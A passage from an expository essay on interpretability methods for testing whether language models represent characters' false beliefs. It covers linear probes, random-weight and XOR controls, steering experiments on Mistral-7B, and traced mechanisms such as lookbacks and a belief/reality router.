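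The dataset has 1,296 video-text pairs, half true-belief and half false-belief, which makes 648 matched stimuli. These stimuli use only 27 maps, or 24 per map. Unless the split holds out whole maps, nearly all the room layouts in the test set will also appear in the training set.

A bigger problem is that a probe can separate the labels without any information about what the yellow triangle believes. For false-belief stories, the positive examples show the video from yellow's point of view, with everything beyond the closed door masked, while the negative examples show the full video. The probe therefore only has to detect the mask. The paper found that probes could decode the protagonist label from many heads, from the middle layers to the last, whereas Zhu and colleagues found few such heads in their text-only model. The paper attributes this difference to the simplicity of the grid world,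 but the mask could also explain much of it.

To check generality, the same paper repeated its probing on MMToM-QA, which contains 134 videos of people looking for things at home. MMToM-QA has no ready-made positive and negative video pairs, so the researchers selected and built true-belief and false-belief examples by hand, with the contrast only in the text. They again found heads whose activations let a linear probe separate the two kinds of example. This supports the claim that the method works on more realistic videos. But because the researchers repeated the method on new data instead of transferring a frozen probe, it doesn't show that a direction found in the grid world marks the same thing in household videos.

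### Changing the definition of truth

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) kept the texts and activations the same and changed the labels. They trained probes in 16 open models to separate true statements from all others. The others included false statements and two kinds that were neither true nor false. "Synthetic" statements were about invented things that no model could have read about, such as the city of Norminsk. "Fictional" statements were about things from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom.

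Dies and colleagues then relabelled one of these kinds as true, retrained the probe, and measured how far its direction and threshold moved and how many of its classifications of true statements changed. Relabelling synthetic statements changed up to 40% of these classifications, with the largest effect on word definitions. Relabelling fictional statements changed at most 8.2%. They attribute the difference to familiarity, because Bikini Bottom appears in the models' training data and the models can distinguish it from real places.

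The number of statements of each type probably explains part of the gap. The word definitions include 3,500 synthetic statements and only 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the statements labelled true were synthetic. But this can't explain all of it, because the same set has 2,448 fictional statements, and relabelling those had little effect. The spelling of names may also contribute. Dies and colleagues found that pairs of adjacent letters occurred about as often in synthetic names as in true and false statements, while fictional names had a distinct pattern. A probe might therefore separate fictional statements from the others partly by the spelling of their names.

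"Stability" here describes the probe, since relabelling moved the probe but did not change the model's activations. How far the probe moved shows how clearly those activations separate the third kind of statement from the true ones.

This method also suits belief probes, because stories about belief have a third case, ignorance. If Ines sees neither Tomas nor Lea, she has no particular belief about where the key is. The experimenter can write such a version of every stimulus and train the probe twice, labelling these rows as false belief the first time and as true belief the second. If both trained probes classify most of the original rows the same way, the activations separate ignorance from both kinds of belief.

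An even simpler test is to apply the original probe, without retraining, to the ignorance rows and check which side of the boundary they fall on. If nearly all of them fall on the false-belief side, the probe may be detecting that Ines missed the last move, whether or not she believes anything false. The experimenter should compare the ignorance rows' scores with those of the matching true-belief and false-belief rows, because the new wording could also have shifted scores relative to the threshold.

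The results of truth probes carry over less well than the method. A truth probe classifies a statement, but the condition label applies to a story that may contain no statement to judge, so a truth direction gives no clear prediction about which side the false-belief stories should fall on. It does give a clear prediction for the oracle label, since "The key is in the red tin" is either true or false in the story. However, truth probes are trained on statements about the real world, and Ines's key is fictional. The experimenter could apply a frozen truth probe to such statements to find out whether the model uses the same direction for truth in a story as for truth about the world. Even a truth probe that works for the oracle label can't be used to probe what Ines believes, because the protagonist label is the opposite in false-belief stories.

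## What linear separability shows about internal representation

Suppose a probe sorts stories correctly even when the people, the wording and the cause of the false belief are all new. It is tempting to conclude that the model understands that Ines is wrong about the key. That conclusion rests on four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the label | Scores on held-out stimuli that beat the text-only baseline and lie outside the null band |
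| The model encodes whether the belief is false | A score that depends on training, exceeds the score for meaningless labels of similar complexity, and carries over to false beliefs with other causes |
| The model uses this information | Changing it in the activations changes the answers in a predictable way, and removing it makes them worse |
| The model attributes a belief to the character | The same internal state guides answers about what the character thinks and does, in many kinds of story |

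Published work often moves from decoding to encoding without comment. Zhu and colleagues write that their best attention heads "implicitly encode" the beliefs of other agents, and *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* uses nearly the same words. Both base the claim on probe accuracy. The claim is trivially true in one sense, because the text determines whether Ines is wrong and the model computes every activation from the text. To be a claim about the model, it has to mean that the model has worked out the answer and holds it in a form that later layers can easily use. Linear separability is decent evidence that the form is easy to use, since later layers, like a linear probe, begin by taking weighted sums. It is much weaker evidence that the model worked out anything about belief.

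### The same network with random weights

Each layer of an untrained language model already mixes the vectors of earlier tokens and applies nonlinear functions to them, and a probe with thousands of weights may find a weighted sum of the result that predicts the label. To check for this, the experimenter repeats the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, keeping the architecture, stories, folds and probe settings the same. If the probe does as well on the copy, its score on the trained model is not evidence of anything the model learned.

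In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks (2024) shuffled the numbers within each block of weights in a copy of LLaMA-2-13B. This keeps the typical size of the weights but destroys what the model learned in training. His texts were true and false statements about cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Probes on the shuffled model could still detect "Alice" and "not", because a given word always enters the network as the same vector, but they could not detect whether the statement was true.

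A probe on a random network would therefore probably sort the Noor stories by the word "not". The key stories are a harder test because both versions contain the same words, so the random network would have to preserve information about their order. If a probe still did well, the label would be easier to compute from word order than the writer intended.

A probe's low score on a model with random weights rules out only one explanation. Training also teaches a model grammar, names and the usual order of events, so a probe may do better on the trained model for reasons unrelated to belief. One reply to Marks's post similarly objects that nobody should expect a random network to contain the general-purpose representations a trained one needs.

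A closer comparison uses a trained network that lacks only the ability in question. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of Gemma-2 9B on recommending flights to a user after seeing the user's earlier choices. One copy had learned from an ideal reasoner that updates its estimate of the user's preferences by Bayes' rule, another had learned from the user's true choices, and the third had no training on the task. Linear probes recovered the ideal recommendation from their activations in 87%, 71% and 37% of cases respectively, where guessing gives 33%. For belief stories, the experimenter could compare a model that answers questions about Ines correctly with a related model that does not.

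### False belief as a combination of two facts

Whether a belief is false depends on two things, what the character thinks and what is so. In the running dataset, two facts about the text are enough to determine the condition label:

| The story names the later move first | Ines saw the person named first | Ines's belief |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | False |
| No | No | True |
| Yes | Yes | True |
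| Yes | No | False |

Her belief is false when exactly one of the two facts holds, which is an exclusive or (XOR). If an activation encodes the two facts only separately, a linear probe can correctly classify at most three of the four kinds of row, or 75%.

The protagonist label in Noor's story has the same structure, so 75% is a more demanding benchmark than 50%. Zhu and colleagues' ten best heads had average accuracies of 76.5% to 78.3% on this label, just above that benchmark. Reporting accuracy separately for the four kinds of row would help, because a probe must do badly on at least one of them if the activations don't encode the combination of the two facts. Their best head was about equally accurate in both conditions, which suggests that it encoded more than the two separate facts. But these accuracies are averages over 100 splits, and the probe could have produced them while failing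 on a different kind of row in each split.

Even near-perfect probe accuracy would not show that a model uses a combination of features, because models may compute such combinations even when they have no use for them. Marks trained probes on the ordinary LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. This combination has no obvious use to a model, yet the probes were almost always right. They still worked after he centred the statements with and without "not" separately, which made "not" itself undetectable. Probes on the shuffled model were right at most 75% of the time.

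A model could likewise combine the two facts in the table without using the result as information about Ines's mind. A probe would then do well on the key stories. The random-weights baseline would not reveal the problem, because this by-product also comes from training.

Readers of the post proposed several explanations. One is that the two facts interfere with each other. Suppose an attention head helps carry both facts to the last token. Its attention weights must add up to one, so it carries less of one fact when it also carries the other. The trace of "the later move comes first" then differs slightly depending on whom Ines saw, and a probe can detect that difference. Another suggestion is that a model computes many combinations early on because it lacks information about which ones it will need.

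The effect is not universal. In preliminary results from another model, one reader could detect the name "Alice" and the sentiment of an Amazon review with over 90% accuracy each, but their combination with at most 75%. Another reader derived a mathematical limit from a theorem by Forster. If $n$ yes-or-no facts can occur in every possible arrangement, and a linear probe can read every XOR of them, including those of three or more facts, the activation needs roughly $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. A width of 4,096 allows at most 24 facts, far fewer than a story contains, so a linear probe cannot read all such combinations in any model. But there are far fewer combinations of only two facts, and the limit does not rule out the one that matters here.

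An experimenter therefore has to measure how readily the model represents arbitrary combinations of facts. She could write two versions of each key story, one beginning "On Monday" and the other "On Tuesday", and train a second probe to detect when either the day is Monday or Ines saw the person named first, but not both. If this probe scores 88% and the probe for the condition label scores 90%, the model probably gives false belief no special status. If the second probe scored 60% instead, that would be much better evidence that it does. The comparison still slightly favours the condition label, because both of its facts concern the same events and the model is therefore more likely to combine them.

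Predicting the gap in advance is better still, as Balcells and colleagues did for belief states in hidden Markov models. They calculated how much more a probe should recover if a language model tracked the belief states than if it tracked only its predictions of the next symbol. Across 40 such models, the surplus in the activations followed the calculated one, and they found no surplus in a case where the theory predicted none. Stories about Ines don't allow such exact calculations, but a probe should still beat what the rival explanations predict, not just chance.

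Combinations can also make a probe fail on new kinds of story. Let $y$ be 1 for a false belief and −1 for a true one, and let $b$ be 1 when the cause is a missed move and −1 when it is a lie. Suppose the activation has two numbers, $py$ for the label and $qyb$ for the combination of label and cause. A difference-of-means probe trained on missed moves learns the direction $(p, q)$, and its score on a story about a lie is

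$$y\,(p^2-q^2)$$

If $p = q$, the score is zero for every such story, although the number for the label has not changed. If $p$ is twice as large as $q$, the probe still classifies every story correctly, but the scores are 40% smaller than in training. In Marks's data, the activations varied less along the combination than along its two parts, which may explain why probes often transfer reasonably well anyway.

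### Steering Mistral-7B

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers change its activations and see how its answers change. Zhu and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model produces its answer. They selected the attention heads with the most accurate probes and added $\alpha\sigma\boldsymbol{\theta}$ to each head's output, where $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is the chosen direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They chose $\alpha$ and the number of heads by trying a grid of values.

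The table gives the results on BigToM's belief questions. The joint direction comes from the four-way probe and points towards statements that are true for the protagonist and false for the oracle. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model and direction | True belief correct | False belief correct | Both correct | Only one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% | 66% |
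| Mistral-7B, random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, towards protagonist "true" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, away from oracle "true" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B, joint | 85% | 66% | 58% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-7B, joint | 63% | 74% | 38% | 61% |

Probes could read the protagonist label from Mistral-7B's activations, but steering along the protagonist direction did not improve the model's answers, so good decoding did not guarantee influence on them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger oracle signal outweighed the change. The direction may also have been wrong for the task. It marks whether an appended statement matches Noor's belief, but the benchmark asks a question with two options, and steering towards "matches" favours neither oat milk nor almond milk. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the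 model does not use Noor's belief when it answers.

Steering along the joint direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs, but it may simply have favoured the outdated answer. Of the four rows in the Noor example, only the false-belief story followed by "The pitcher contains oat milk" is true for the protagonist and false for the oracle. A push towards that row could raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones, as happened in both models, without making either model better at following what Noor saw.

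The last column helps to test this. The correct answers to the two versions are opposites, so a model that ignores what Noor saw and always gives the same answer gets exactly one version right. In Mistral-7B, the share of stories with only one correct answer fell from 66% to 35%, so steering made it more sensitive to what she saw. In DeepSeek-7B the share rose from 46% to 61%. Its accuracy on false beliefs increased by 27 points, but it got both versions right hardly more often than before. (Some wrong answers were in an invalid format, so these shares only approximate how often a model repeated its answer.)

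Whatever the direction represents, Mistral's improvement is good evidence that the model uses some difference between the true-belief and false-belief versions of the story, though that difference may be only the word "not". Zhu and colleagues added the same vector to both versions, so the vector carried no information about what Noor saw. For example, if the model's preference for "oat milk" over "almond milk" is −3 in the true-belief version and −1 in the false-belief version, it answers "almond milk" to both. Adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, and both answers become correct. The model's preference already differed between the versions before the vector was added, although its answer did not.

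Random directions are a weak control because they don't push the model towards either answer. A better control would be a direction learned from stories in which the milk changes and nobody is present to have a belief about it. If pushing Mistral along that direction, towards the original milk, improved its answers about Noor as much as the joint direction does, there would be no reason to call the joint direction a representation of belief.

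Zhu and colleagues offer two further reasons to take it seriously. The directions from belief questions also raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about what a mistaken character will do next, from 30% to 40%. They also found that the parts of the story that most affected activations along these directions were the event, the sentence about whether the character perceived it, and her desires and first actions. The directions therefore respond to the relevant parts of the story, but a preference for outdated answers would also improve accuracy on the action questions.

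*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related concern that the probe directions it uses for steering may encode shortcuts tied to their training tasks. Such a direction would work only on those tasks, like a small add-on module. The paper therefore applied probes trained on mathematical and knowledge-heavy questions, without retraining, to factual questions outside their training data, with positive results. A corresponding test for a belief direction would be to find it in stories where a character misses an object being moved, then use it to steer answers about lies.

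### What the probe reads and what moves the answer

A probe's direction usually combines many features of the activation, and those that contribute most to the probe's score may not be the ones that affect the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, distinguished these two groups of features for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and then by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False".

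The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features affected the probe's score much more than the shared features did.

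Part of this result follows from the design, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their effect on the answer. The contrast also shrank to 12% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly is more informative. It is above the 1% for random features, which suggests that the probe's direction is connected with the answers, but only weakly. Choosing features by how active they were as well as how well they aligned with the probe worked better, and sixteen features chosen this way changed 17.6% of the answers. The probe's weights alone were therefore a poor guide to what the model used, and there is no obvious reason why belief probes should be different.

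The flight recommendations led to a similar conclusion. When Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded a model's estimate of the user's preferences and its choice between flights, only the accuracy of the decoded choice predicted better recommendations. They could change recommendations by inserting a preference estimate into the activations. This worked best in the layers where probes had found the estimate, but no single token or layer accounted for the whole effect. The copy of the model trained on users' true choices also encoded more information about preferences than it used.

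### Lookbacks

Other researchers have started from the answer and traced the computation backwards. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds. According to their account, it does so in four steps:

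1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind to appear.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that belong with it.
3. When a question names a character and a container, it brings their marks to the last token, matches them with the stored copies, and retrieves the mark of the right drink, such as "second".
4. It uses this mark to find the second drink in the story and fetch the word itself, such as "coffee".

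Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. Information can stay where it first appeared, and the model retrieves it only when a question makes it relevant.

One experiment tested the account by copying activations between stories. In one story the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was "coffee". In another, tea came first and was the correct answer. The experiment copied the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. Beyond layer 56, the answer became "tea", because the activation already held the word. Between layers 34 and 52 it became "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At that stage the activation held something like "the first drink", and the model used it to retrieve the first drink in the coffee story.

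When the text says which character can see the other, the model forms another mark for that relation and uses it to retrieve what the observed character did. In these stories, a character who missed an action has no belief about the drink, so the correct answer is "unknown". The main experiments therefore concern knowledge and ignorance more than false belief, although Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM. They used only stories that the model answered correctly, so their account does not explain why it sometimes fails.

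### A value slot and a router

Steele and colleagues looked for where a model separates what Anna believes from what is true. They searched for a subspace, a small set of directions, that controls the colour in the model's answer. A subspace does this if replacing only the part of an activation that lies in it with the same part from another text changes the answer to that text's colour, for example from "blue" to "red".

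They found such a subspace at the word for the colour and call it the value slot. It does not distinguish belief from reality. Depending on the model, a subspace fitted to questions about Anna's belief changed answers about the cup's real colour 87% to 95% as effectively as it changed answers about her belief. The models also use largely the same slot for beliefs stated outright and beliefs worked out from what a character saw. But only the beliefs that have to be worked out depend on what the character saw. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases.

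The separation appeared at the last token of the question instead, in what the paper calls the router. A few dimensions of the activation from a text about a different object in a different colour were copied into the question about the cup. If those dimensions had carried a colour, the answer would have changed to the foreign colour. Instead, it switched between the cup's real colour and the one Anna believed in, in every case. The copied dimensions therefore selected whether the model reported reality or Anna's belief, rather than carrying a colour. Separate subspaces controlled the switch to belief and the switch to reality, and each had little effect when used for the other.

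The model may not normally rely on a subspace found by searching for successful swaps. Steele and colleagues therefore also removed the router from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about belief fell from 96% to zero and correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence of use than steering, because it shows how the model performs without the information. The router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", though they tested this on only one model. They locate both mechanisms only to between a quarter and three quarters of the model's depth, not to particular layers or heads.

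Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe at the word for the colour to classify whether the colour came from the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe was right every time at every layer from 1 to 28. They had grouped the folds, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance. Yet the part of the activation that controls the colour in the answer does not distinguish the two clauses, so the information the probe decoded is not what selects the answer. The probe probably detected the nearby words "believes" and "in reality".

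A probe could therefore pick up very different things depending on where it reads:

| Place | What the interventions found | What a probe could detect |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about who sees whom | A mark for which character observes which | Whom Ines saw, which is only half of what makes her belief false |
| The word for the colour or drink | The value, with marks for the character and object it belongs to | The value, and whether the clause is about belief or reality |
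| The end of the question, in middle layers | The router, and a mark for the position of the answer in the story | Whose view the question asks for, or "first" and "second" |
| The end of the question, in late layers | The word the model is about to produce | The answer itself |

Neither account includes a component that marks a belief as false. A model could answer every question about Ines and the key by tracking both tins and selecting one when asked, without ever comparing them. The model would then not need to compute the experimenter's condition label, and a probe that reads the label could be detecting a by-product. This is an inference from the two accounts that neither group of researchers draws. It suggests that the content of the belief, such as whether Ines thinks the key is in its first or second place, may be a better target for a probe than the condition label. Lookbacks are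 also a reason to read activations after a question about Ines, not only at the end of the story.

### When to speak of belief attribution

Even a representation that the model uses might not count as a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common way to decide, in which researchers list the functions that beliefs normally have and then check whether a candidate state in the network performs them. Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use can serve as such a list.

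In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads against these requirements. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was moderate, and directions learned from diverse data were consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support ascribing beliefs to language models under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

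Their study concerns what a model itself may believe, whereas a belief probe concerns what the model thinks a character believes. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, but the requirements are easy to adapt. A representation of Ines's belief should be accurate about where she thinks the key is. It should be coherent, so that it does not represent her as thinking the key is in both tins at once. It should be uniform, whether her false belief comes from a missed move, a lie or a wrong label. The model should also use it in its answers.

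Herrmann and Levinstein warn that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. They expect many structures in a network to be approximately coherent, even across a wider range of sentences, but think accuracy and use can help pick out plausible candidates. They treat uniformity as a matter of degree, and as particularly valuable because a uniform representation would let researchers read a model's beliefs in areas where they have no labels. They also allow that a model might have beliefs in some sense without any single representation of them. On that view, a model could attribute beliefs to Ines even if the probe fails. For example, the model might represent lies and missed moves separately and still answer sensibly about both.

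A sceptic can point out that most probing results show only that a label can be decoded, not that the model uses it. The protagonist and condition labels are combinations of simpler facts, and a model may encode these combinations incidentally. Steering along a probe's direction can change the answers by favouring one answer option, as seems to have happened in DeepSeek-7B. The mechanisms that researchers have traced so far do not need a false-belief signal.

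But the sceptic cannot easily explain the interventions on painted cups. The two versions of those stories contain the same words, a model cannot answer by simple copying, and changing only which painter Carol saw changes the answer almost every time. This supports the modest claim that some models with seven billion parameters or more keep track of what a character saw and use it to answer questions about what she thinks. The evidence comes from interventions rather than probe accuracy, and it covers only short stories with a few templates.

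Showing that a model attributes beliefs requires evidence from a wider range of behaviour. A person who understands that Noor is mistaken can also predict that she will serve the customer the wrong milk. Steele and colleagues tested only which colour a model names, and say that they did not test predictions of action. The BigToM scores that Zhu and colleagues report suggest that a model can be better at judging beliefs than at predicting the actions that follow from them. On false-belief stories, GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the questions about belief correctly but only 19% of those about action, while GPT-4 scored 98% and 81%. Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may well do better. For a current open model, the informative experiment would be to find the state that controls its answers about what Noor thinks, change it, and see whether its predictions about what she does change too. *Still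 no lie detector for language models* (2025) argues that whether language models have beliefs is an empirical question that general arguments about their training cannot settle. The same seems true of whether they attribute beliefs to others.
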